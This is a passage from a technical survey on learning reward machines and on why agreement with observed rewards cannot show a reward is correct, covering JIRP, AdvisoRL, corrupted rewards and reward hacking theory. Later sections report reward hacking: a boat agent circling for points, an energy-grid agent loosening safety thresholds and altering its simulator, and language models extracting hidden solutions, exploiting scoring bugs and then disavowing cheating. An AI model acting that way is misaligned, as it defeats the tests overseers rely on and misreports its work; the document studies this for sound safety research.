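The larger memory makes the policy harder to learn, because the correct action may depend on everything in the stack. A stack of up to ten symbols, drawn from four possible symbols, has about 1.4 million possible contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top few symbols. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the way back, which leaves five cases, including the empty stack. Machines with two or more counters can express even more reward functions than machines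 with one stack, but the policy then has to account for the value of every counter. Varricchione and colleagues give the agent its pushdown machine, so their work does not show how an agent could infer one from its rewards.

If a hypothesis keeps growing without end, the designer can look for the cause in the sample. If two traces have the same labels but different rewards, adding a stack won't help, because the labels don't determine the reward. Conflicting rewards scattered over many nearby values suggest noise, while rewards that switch between a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, suggest wrong or missing labels. If no traces conflict and each counterexample involves a longer count than the one before, the reward may need unlimited memory.

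### Choosing the tolerance

In SRMI, a machine can also grow because the tolerance is too small. A larger tolerance prevents false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. The exact value matters in the Mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, where the marketplace reward is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1.2 for one metal and between 0.9 and 1.3 for the other. The means are 1.0 and 1.1, and the correct tolerance is 0.2.

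The correct machine has separate states for carrying each metal. A smaller machine treats them as the same and predicts one mean for both. To rule it out, the agent must receive two payments that differ by more than twice the tolerance, since no single prediction is then close enough to both. The table shows how the tolerance affects both kinds of error:

| Tolerance | Chance that a delivery contradicts the correct machine | Chance that one delivery of each metal rules out the smaller machine |
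| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 0.22 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.15, one delivery in four is a false alarm. The payments for two deliveries of the same metal also have a 6% chance of differing by more than 0.3, which makes the agent look for a nonexistent difference in their histories. At 0.20 there are no false alarms, but the agent may need many deliveries to tell the metals apart. After ten deliveries of each metal, there is still a 24% chance that one prediction fits every payment, and after twenty of each, about 3%. SRMI may take longer because it stores only the traces that contradict its current hypothesis.

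With a tolerance of 0.25, the agent can't rule out the smaller machine however many deliveries it makes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the better metal is worth up to nine extra steps, but an agent that predicts the same payment for both metals has little reason to make the detour. A designer could easily choose this tolerance by estimating the noise from the rewards, since payments at the marketplace range from 0.8 to 1.3 and half the width of that range is 0.25.

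## When a person's written specification conflicts with the observed rewards

A designer usually knows something about the task before training starts, and writing it down can save the agent many episodes. The observed rewards may contradict this specification, and AdvisoRL, an extension of JIRP by Neider and colleagues, always follows the observed rewards when they do. This is sensible if the designer was guessing at R, but if the designer was describing U, the algorithm discards evidence that the reward is wrong.

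### Advice that narrows the search

The designer writes the advice as one or more finite automata. Like a reward machine, each automaton reads a sequence of labels, but it only accepts or rejects the sequence and outputs no rewards. The last step of a sequence may earn a positive reward only if the automaton accepts the sequence. Neider and colleagues chose this yes-or-no form because people find it easier to rule behaviour out than to give exact reward values.

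Formally, an automaton D is compatible with a reward machine A if the following holds for every non-empty label sequence ℓ₁…ℓₖ, where r₁…rₖ are the rewards that A outputs for it:

rₖ > 0 implies that D accepts ℓ₁…ℓₖ.

This restricts rewards in one direction only. A machine that outputs 0 for everything is compatible with any advice.

AdvisoRL adds the advice to JIRP's loop as follows.

1. The agent starts with a hypothesis that is compatible with every automaton.
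2. After each episode, it checks the trace against the automata as well as against H. If a positive reward followed a label sequence that an automaton rejects, the agent deletes that automaton.
3. Whenever the sample or the advice changes, it infers the smallest machine that reproduces the sample and is compatible with the remaining automata. Extra constraints in the SAT formula enforce the compatibility.

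The agent deletes an automaton after a single conflicting trace and never restores it, so one detector error can permanently remove correct advice. For example, if the detector misses a coffee pickup, an ordinary delivery looks like a reward for visiting the office without coffee.

Neider and colleagues prove that JIRP's guarantees for the hypothesis and the policy still hold if episodes last at least as many steps as the larger of 2|M|(|A| + 1)*n* and |M|(|A| + 1)², where *n* is the number of states in the largest advice automaton. For the six-cell coffee floor, with a two-state reward machine and a four-state automaton, the minimum is 144 steps.

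The office task used to measure the benefit requires the agent to visit b, d, b again and g, in that order. Most of the advice tested gives the beginning of this order. For example, the advice "b, d" rules out any positive reward until the agent has visited b and later d. The table shows medians over 30 runs, except for the last row, which shows averages.

| | No advice | b | b, d | b, d, b | b, d, b, g |
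| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps to an optimal policy | 454,500 | 307,500 | 189,000 | 144,000 | 142,500 |
| Time spent on inference | 149 s | 13.9 s | 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Number of inferences | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Even with the whole order, the agent needs more than 140,000 steps, because it must still learn how to move. Correct advice can also help only a little. When the advice named only the final destination, g, the agent needed fewer training steps than without advice but spent more time on inference. In the taxi task, the agent reached the optimal reward with only two of the five pieces of advice, both including the label that appears when the taxi picks up the passenger.

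The only result Neider and colleagues report for wrong advice is that the agent quickly eliminated it and converged to an optimal policy. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) give more detail in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, for a driving task in which the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the advice. They averaged five runs and found that an agent whose wrong advice was not replaced might take longer to converge than one without advice.

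Such a delay is plausible because wrong advice rules out a reward that R actually gives, and an agent that expects too little reward discovers its mistake only by accident.

### Correct advice that the rewards contradict

Suppose a designer writes "coffee, then office, without breaking the ornament", but the implemented reward is 1 for any coffee delivery, as in the earlier example with the decorations. In the traces below, c means coffee, o means the office and * means breaking the ornament. Blank steps are left out.

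The agent first delivers coffee with the ornament intact, producing the trace (c, o) with rewards (0, 1). Without advice, the agent hypothesised from a single delivery that every visit to the office earns a reward. The advice excludes that hypothesis, and the smallest remaining machine has three states: one before the pickup, one with coffee, and one for a broken ornament, after which nothing earns a reward.

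Later, a random move takes the agent across the ornament while it is carrying coffee. The trace is (c, *, o). Under H, the rewards should be (0, 0, 0), but the agent receives (0, 0, 1). The automaton rejects this sequence, so AdvisoRL deletes the automaton. If the agent kept it, it could never find another hypothesis, because the sample requires a reward of 1 for the sequence and the advice rules out any positive reward.

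The deletion removes both the clause about the ornament and the requirement to get coffee first, which no trace contradicted. The sample contains only successful deliveries, each with a reward of 1 at the office, so the smallest machine that fits again rewards every visit to the office. The agent must now rediscover that it needs coffee. The designer can avoid this by writing two automata, one for "coffee before office" and one for "ornament intact", so that AdvisoRL deletes only the second.

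Either way, H eventually matches R, and the agent has no reason to spare the ornament.

Neider and colleagues describe advice as the user's best knowledge about the reward function. On that reading, AdvisoRL behaved correctly, because observed rewards should override a guess about R. But if the designer meant the sentence as a statement of U, it was correct and R was wrong. In that case, the trace (c, *, o) was evidence of reward misspecification, and the algorithm responded by deleting the agent's only record of what the designer intended.

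Some mismatches between the advice and R produce no such conflict. Suppose the designer also wants tea deliveries, and the advice accepts them, but R gives no reward for tea. No trace can contradict the advice, because accepting a sequence only means that it may earn a reward.

### Comparing the learned machine with the written one

A program can present the conflict to the designer as a question instead of deleting the advice. The designer writes a complete reward machine, W, which specifies a reward for every step. The agent infers a second machine, H, from the observed rewards alone, and the program keeps both.

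To compare them, the program builds their product, a machine whose states are pairs of one state from H and one from W. Both machines read the same labels. Starting from the pair of start states, the program explores the pairs in order of distance until some label earns different rewards in the two machines. In the ornament example, H has two states and W has three, and the machines can reach four of the six pairs:

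| State of H | State of W | Labels that lead there | Reward for o in H | Reward for o in W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no coffee | no coffee | none (start) | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | coffee | c | 1 | 1 |
| no coffee | ornament broken | * | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | ornament broken | c, * or *, c | 1 | 0 |

All other labels earn 0 in both machines, so the shortest sequences on which the machines differ are (c, *, o) and (*, c, o). In general, the shortest such sequence never has more steps than there are pairs.

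The program can now show the designer one episode in which the agent picks up coffee, breaks the ornament and delivers the coffee. The learned machine gives a reward of 1 and the written machine gives 0. If the designer wants 0 and H is right about this episode, R is misspecified. If the designer is happy with 1, W was too strict.

The comparison proves only that two explicit documents differ. To draw a conclusion about R, the designer needs an H that is accurate at least for the sequence in question. Suppose the agent has experienced (c, *, o) but never (*, c, o). H's prediction for the second sequence is an extrapolation, and the difference may disappear once the agent tries that sequence. A sequence from a recorded episode is safer to show the designer, and it is certain to be attainable.

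The designer must also have written the intention down. If W leaves out the ornament too, it matches H and the search finds nothing. The search also finds nothing if the detector has no label for a broken ornament, because neither machine can then tell a careful delivery from a careless one.

Some differences are harmless. A programmer might add a reward of 0.1 for picking up coffee, to speed up learning. The search would then return the one-step sequence (c), and the program would have to keep searching to find the difference involving the ornament.

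Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use the same kind of question to learn what a person wants, without using rewards. Their learner keeps every temporal-logic formula, up to a size limit, that fits the person's answers so far. It finds an execution that its current formula and another candidate classify differently, and asks the person whether that execution is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one of the two formulas.

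In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The current formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, while a rival formula also forbids another pickup before that delivery. The sequence (pickup, pickup, deliver) satisfies only the current formula. The user rejects the sequence, so the learner switches to the rival formula.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. The learner identified every target when it compared all rival candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when it considered any execution, and 2.5 when it considered only those possible in a given environment. A program that knew the target answered the questions, so the experiment does not measure how often people would misjudge an execution.

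### Can people find the error by reading the machine?

A designer could also skip the comparison and read H directly. A reward machine is often small enough to print, and its labels have meanings, unlike the weights of a neural network. In the ornament example, a careful reader might notice that no transition depends on *.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes reward machines written by a language model as interpretable and easy to modify. In one task, the agent must pick up a key, and the first machine did not account for the agent dropping it. A person pointed this out, and the language model added the missing transition. Successes like this do not show how often readers overlook an error.

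Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, measured how well people judge specifications written in a related notation, signal temporal logic. They gave 62 adults 30 cases each. Each case included a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification of one team's plans. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every plan that met it would win, that no plan could meet it, or that some plans that met it would lose.

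Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for those that allowed a loss. They were almost equally confident in their correct and incorrect answers.

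People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula. They also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

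A two-state reward machine is easier to read than most of these specifications, so the 45% figure does not apply to it directly. The errors are still a warning, because participants tended to miss faults that allow a bad outcome, and a machine that omits the ornament has this kind of fault. A designer who is shown a concrete episode does not have to work out everything the machine allows, but someone must first write down the intention that the program uses to generate the episode.

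### Specifications written by language models

A language model can write the specification from a plain-English description. Whether anyone then discovers a mistake depends on the signal that triggers a revision.

The system of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues detects a conflict when the agent receives a positive reward for a trace that the advice rejects. The agent then adds the trace to the prompt and requests new advice from GPT-3.5, up to a fixed number of queries. In one driving task, the advice required the car to pass a particular intersection, but R rewarded reaching the destination by any route. After a counterexample, the model correctly dropped this requirement. Under the same procedure, the agent in the ornament example would keep requesting new advice until the advice permitted breaking the ornament.

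Other systems use the written machine to generate rewards. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), one model writes a reward machine and another detects its events in images. The agent learns from recorded episodes that contain no rewards, so all rewards come from the written machine and none can reveal a mistake in it. The method has no step for revising the machine after tests.

Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's rewards to those from the environment. A second language model criticises each draft, and a person can take over as critic. In their robot arm tasks, a person stepped in because the rewards led the agent to behaviour such as grasping an object without moving it to its target. The person rescaled the rewards but kept the same events. They made this revision because they recognised the behaviour as unwanted, not because a reward prediction had failed.

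When language models write reward functions as program code, the signal usually comes from a trial agent:

- *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent briefly and revises the code, with a diagnosis of the failure, if the agent's success rate is below a threshold.
- *MLREF* (2026) presents a system that revises separate modules of the code using feedback from training, and can return to earlier versions after failures.
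- *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that the true measure of performance is unavailable during the search. The system revises the code on the basis of the trained agent and, optionally, written comments from a person.
- *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the language model devise its own performance measures and refine the reward against them.

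A success rate can reveal an error in the reward only if the definition of success doesn't contain the same error. If success means "coffee delivered", an agent that breaks an ornament on every trip scores 100%. When the same model writes both the reward and the performance measure, both may contain the same misreading of the task.

Running the code is an even weaker test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a program can omit a constraint and still run successfully, with no sign of the omission.

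Concrete counterexamples are more useful to a model that has to correct its work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compares four kinds of feedback on a language model's answers to 65 safety questions about a machine:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct in the end |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.4% |
| A general rejection | 58.5% |
| The violated requirement | 80.0% |
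| The violated requirement and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

Two other systems use counterexamples. In *PatchWorld* (2026), a language model writes a program that simulates an environment and repairs the program when its predictions differ from recorded steps. The system accepts a repair only if the program also does better on a broader set of recordings. The loop resembles JIRP's, with a language model in place of the SAT solver. In a test from *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026), a program compared finite-state machines written by a language model with correct ones and returned the transitions that differed. Among the faulty machines with ten states, the model corrected seven on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third.

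In all three cases, the counterexamples came from a source the researchers already trusted: formal requirements, recordings or a correct machine. Recorded rewards can serve as that source when the aim is to describe R, but not when it is to describe U, because the recording of (c, *, o) in the ornament example includes the reward that the designer did not want to give.

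## Why agreement with observed rewards does not show that the objective is right

If the designer has written nothing down, or has left the same thing out of both the specification and the reward, the agent has only its traces as evidence. No analysis of them can establish whether R matches what the designer wanted.

### Two designers, one set of traces

A trace depends on how the environment responds to actions, which labels the detector outputs, and what reward R assigns. It also depends on the agent's choices, which follow from its earlier traces and some random numbers, but it does not depend on U.

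Suppose two designers, Ines and Tom, put the same agent on the same coffee floor, with the same detector and the same R. Ines wants only coffee. Tom also wants the carpet to stay clean, but he forgot to include that in the reward. If both runs use the same random numbers, the agent produces identical traces in both offices. JIRP computes its sample, hypotheses and policy from the traces, so these are identical too. A program that certified the objective as correct from this output would be right about Ines but wrong about Tom.

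Neither more episodes nor a better inference method would help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the agent processes its traces. The convergence theorem guarantees only that H comes to match R, and R is the same in both offices.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a designer is equally likely to care about the carpet or not. The observer also knows that designers who don't care always write this R, and that designers who do care forget the carpet 30% of the time and then write the same R. Once the agent has found R, the probability that the designer doesn't care is 1 / (1 + 0.3), or about 77%. Another million episodes would not change this probability. The 30% came from knowledge about designers, which the traces don't contain.

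The argument breaks down if something links R to U, or if U can affect the traces in some other way:

- R may be the objective by definition, as in a game.
- The designer may have checked R in some situations and know that U is simple. Suppose every reward on a small test floor is right, U needs at most two machine states, and only one such machine fits the test traces. A reward elsewhere that contradicts this machine then reveals a fault in R.
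- Someone may know how designers make mistakes, as in the 77% calculation. Inverse reward design relies on an assumption of this sort. A label that R never uses can be a clue, since people seldom define a carpet event unless they care about a carpet, although several tasks may share one detector.
- The designer may watch and intervene. If Tom sees the stains and changes R, his wishes affect the later traces, and the two runs diverge.

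In each case, the extra information comes from a person and not from the comparison of H with the observed rewards.

### A carpet without a label

On the six-cell floor, the coffee machines are at the top left and bottom right, and the office is between them in the right column. Suppose Tom's carpet lies in the doorway between the lower coffee machine and the office, and the agent ruins the carpet whenever it goes through. No label records the damage. Tom wants a reward of 1 for a delivery that leaves the carpet clean and 0 for any other episode. The agent already has the correct machine for R, and γ = 0.9.

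| Route | Labels | Carpet | Wanted (U) | Paid (R) | Predicted (H) | Return under R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, up | c, o | ruined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| up, up, right, down | blank, c, blank, o | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| right, left, up, right | c, blank, blank, o | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |

The agent takes the two-step route and ruins the carpet on every delivery. Its random actions sometimes lead it along a clean route, but those rewards also match the predictions. The agent observes the move through the doorway as a change in its position and has a Q-value for that move, but the test that triggers a revision uses only labels and rewards.

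Adding a carpet label alone would not expose the mistake. As with the labelled ornament, the agent would mispredict at most one reward and then learn that a delivery across the carpet earns the same reward as any other. The label lets a reward machine express what Tom wants, but he still has to implement it in R.

### An empty cup that pays

A fault in R can also cause an alarm. Suppose someone replaces the lower coffee machine with a rack of empty cups, and the detector reports e when the agent takes one. A sensor in the office should release the reward only for a full cup, but a fault makes it respond to any cup. R now gives 1 for coffee or an empty cup, while U still gives 1 only for coffee.

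The agent has learned from earlier deliveries that the office pays after c. It has never taken an empty cup, and its current machine happens to treat e like a blank step. Coffee now requires the four-step route through the top-left corner, which has a return of 0.729. A random action takes the agent to the rack, and the agent then goes up into the office. For the resulting trace (e, o), H predicts rewards of (0, 0), but the observed rewards are (0, 1). The agent therefore stores the trace and infers a new machine, in which e leads to the same state as c.

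The revision replaced a prediction that matched the designer's wishes, though only by luck, with one that matches the sensor fault.

The agent's earlier training now helps it exploit the fault. If the new machine's "has a cup" state is equivalent to the old "has coffee" state, JIRP copies the old Q-table. Suppose this table already has a value close to 1 for stepping up from the rack into the office. With α = 0.5, the next visit to the rack raises the new entry for going right at the start from 0 to about 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. The entry for going up towards the coffee machine is also new and may still be 0. Even when the agent has fully learned both routes, bringing the empty cup has a return of 0.9 and bringing coffee has a return of 0.729, so it stops bringing coffee.

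This alarm looks the same to the agent as the one that refuted H₁, its early belief that every office visit pays:

| Trace | Predicted (H) | Observed (R) | Wanted (U) | Needs repair | JIRP changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blank, o | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | H | H |
| e, o | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | R | H |

An alarm shows that H and R differ, but whether someone should correct the hypothesis or the reward depends on U. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, a mismatch only leads to a new hypothesis, so the agent always acts as if H were wrong. The trace (e, o) stays in the sample, where a person could still find it, but once H includes the fault in R, empty cups cause no more alarms.

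### What a corrupted reward can cost

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) calculated how badly an agent can do when it can't trust its rewards. In their model, every state has a true reward (corresponding to U), and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent receives (corresponding to R). The model covers badly chosen scores, broken sensors and agents that tamper with their own reward signal. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

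An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the true reward function. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Suppose the robot receives 1 per step in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. These values are correct in the first world, but in the mirror world the shower is worth 0 and baking cakes is worth 1. A robot that spends a share *f* of its time in the shower and the rest baking has a regret per step of 1 − *f* in the first world and *f* in the mirror world. The larger of the two is at least 0.5, half the maximum possible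 regret of 1.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states could be corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards were common. They also considered a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the rewards it receives only as evidence. Even under these assumptions, its average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.9 with ten such states.

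After seeing every state's reward, the agent settles on a favourite state. For almost any prior beliefs, one can construct another world where the agent receives the same rewards, but its favourite state is worth the least and a state that looked worst is worth the most. This requires only two states to be corrupt.

They rejected the natural assumption that the true reward is always close to the received one, because every example in their introduction violates it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* cites their impossibility result, but its tolerance for noise doesn't help when a sensor consistently gives full reward for an empty cup.

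### Evidence that the fault does not reach

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot in the shower has nothing to check its sensor against. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied agents that can also learn about a state without being in it, for example from a supervisor's actions, from stories or from occasional careful evaluations by a person.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the reports an agent receives are unreliable in at most one of the rooms. An ordinary agent, which receives reports only about the room it is in, receives 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0, if room 2 is faulty, or both be 1, if room 1 is faulty. Now suppose the agent receives reports about both rooms in each room, and all of them give 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. Any other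 pair of true rewards would require faults in both rooms, so the agent can be certain that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

Suppose at most *q* states give unreliable reports. The agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2*q* different states. With more than 2*q* states, a majority vote gives the right answer.

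This solution works better for the empty cup than for the carpet. The cup sensor fails in one place, so a majority of reports from elsewhere could correct it. But if Tom forgot the carpet when he instructed three human evaluators, all three may approve a delivery that ruins it, and a majority vote would not catch the mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that even with this richer data, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every report is corrupt in a consistent way without further assumptions.

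They also examined agents that choose at random among options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If 100 options look good and two of them have corrupt rewards, such an agent picks a corrupt one about 2% of the time. The agent gives up some reward to lower this risk, and the method works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### When an imperfect reward is safe to optimise

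A mismatch between R and U does no harm if it never changes what the agent does, as with decorations that lie off the shortest route. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that improving a policy under an imperfect reward, called a proxy, never makes it worse under the true one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

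J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, the functions disagree about which policy is better. In Tom's office, R gives the direct route 0.9 and a clean route 0.729, while U gives them 0 and 0.729, so the pair is hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner values those two rooms twice as much. The pair of proxy and true reward is therefore hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another under this proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

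This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.5 and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0), but the owner values the second more (1 against 0.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so slight changes in a policy can trade one term against another. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that are close to optimal, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

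For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is provably an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. But to choose such a proxy, the designer has to know how it relates to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the agent would never discover the policy on which they disagree. A hackable reward therefore may not lead to hacking. They report that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found hacking in five of its nine settings. They also say that hacking can appear suddenly, with the true reward rising along with the proxy for a while and then collapsing. The empty cup would produce this pattern. Coffee deliveries would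 become more frequent during training until the agent found the rack, then fall towards zero while the return under R rose from 0.729 to 0.9.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test, which compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose that Tom's staff always carry coffee by a clean route. R and U agree on everything they do, so R looks like an excellent proxy. But the trained agent scores 0 under U and the staff score 0.729, so the agent is reward hacking. The test needs U to score both policies, and U can't be derived from the agent's hypothesis.

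### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information a proxy must contain about the designer's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. The designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns about its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper defines a result as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold. This threshold is no higher than the value of the best policy chosen without any information, but higher than the value of competently pursuing an unrelated goal.

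The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy needs for the agent to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × D(threshold, *v*).

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The value *v* is slightly above that of pursuing an unrelated goal, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.5 and *v* = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. The bound grows with 1/*p* because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so must identify many.

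The paper applies this to an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do serious damage. The paper estimates that describing one acceptable future for such a system might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

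These figures depend on strong assumptions. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which isn't true of Tom, who dislikes a ruined carpet whichever route the agent took. A second theorem lets outcomes within a known group share the same value, and the paper argues that the bound can remain just as large if similar outcomes tend to be achievable together. Both theorems also assume that what the designer wants is independent of what is achievable. They cover only proxies fixed in advance, not objectives that the designer keeps updating, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper also proves that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

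The same counting argument applies to JIRP. If the environment and the labels don't depend on U, the traces can't contain more information about U than R does, so a better hypothesis adds none of the missing bits about U. It does make the agent better at earning R, and in this model the danger comes from competence at a flawed objective.

### A boat race and a software test

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known case of specification gaming, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire,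 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points were a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to the goal, and that they had changed the optimal policy.

Suppose JIRP had controlled the boat, with labels for hitting a target and for finishing. If H specified a reward only for the first hit on each target, the first repeated hit would have caused an alarm, and the agent would have learned that every hit is rewarded. The alarm would have helped the agent discover the exploit, and from then on H would have predicted every reward in the lagoon correctly.

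METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a language model's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. In a post that OpenAI reviewed and approved before publication, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated in the same test setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The Decoder adds that METR regards neither value as reliable.

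Whether a JIRP-style agent would have raised an alarm on these tasks depends on the labels. If the only label were "tests passed", a copied solution would look the same as real work and cause no alarm, as with the ruined carpet. If another label recorded access to a hidden solution, H might at first predict no reward for using one. The first rewarded use would then cause an alarm, and the agent would add the loophole to H, as it did with the empty cup. METR separated the cheating from the real successes by examining the runs, which contain evidence that is missing from the score.

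The models may have had such evidence too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes earlier models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code. When asked, these models disavowed cheating, and METR concluded that they could understand what users wanted. A language model can learn about people's intentions from its instructions and training text, so the argument about Ines and Tom doesn't limit what it can know about U. But METR's examples show that a model can have this knowledge and still exploit bugs in the scoring code.

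### When the reward is the objective

None of this is a problem if the reward defines the task. For someone who wants the highest possible CoastRunners score, the boat in the lagoon is a success. Likewise, in the JIRP experiments, the researchers chose a reward machine and tested whether the agent could find it and earn the optimal reward. U and R were therefore the same by definition, and agreement with R was the right test.

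The stipulation covers the score, but not every conclusion people draw from it. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games because it assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent's result accurately measured its points but was misleading as a measure of racing. Likewise, a time horizon of 270 hours might correctly summarise how often a model passed the tests but be weak evidence of how much software work it could do.

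Even when U and R differ, an accurate hypothesis can help a person inspect the reward. In the office with the empty cups, nobody wrote down the rule that an empty cup earns a reward. The rule exists only in the behaviour of a faulty sensor, and the agent's final machine is the first explicit statement of it. A program could list the shortest label sequences that earn a reward under this machine, which are (c, o) and (e, o). Tom would probably notice the second one at once. For the office with the carpet, the shortest is (c, o), which is what he would expect.

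## Checking the reward against human feedback or other independent evidence

Tom forgot the carpet when he wrote the reward, but he might notice the damage if someone showed him recordings of two deliveries and asked which he preferred. His answer would depend on what he wants, so it could contain information about U that observed rewards lack. Several methods use such evidence to correct a reward, or to identify where an agent should not rely on the reward.

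### Repairing a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents preference-based reward repair (PBRR). The method starts with a reward that somebody has already written, called the proxy, and corrects it using people's comparisons of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in an episode.

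They define a proxy as misspecified in a given environment if

J(optimal policy for the proxy) < J(optimal policy for the true objective),

where J is the expected return under the true objective, U. In Tom's office, the optimal policy for R takes the direct route and scores 0 under U, while a clean route scores 0.729, so R is misspecified. As with the decorations that lay off the shortest route, an omission that never changes what the agent does would not count.

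PBRR leaves the proxy unchanged and adds a correction *g* for each transition:

corrected reward(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = proxy(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *g*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

The correction is a neural network whose input is the agent's state and action rather than labels, so it can penalise the move through Tom's doorway even though no label records the damage. If the objective depends on earlier steps, the state must include the relevant information about those steps.

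Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current corrected reward, which in the first round is just the proxy.
2. Record *k* trajectories from this agent and *k* from a reference policy, such as an imitation of how people do the task.
3. For each of the *k*² pairs, ask a person which trajectory is better.
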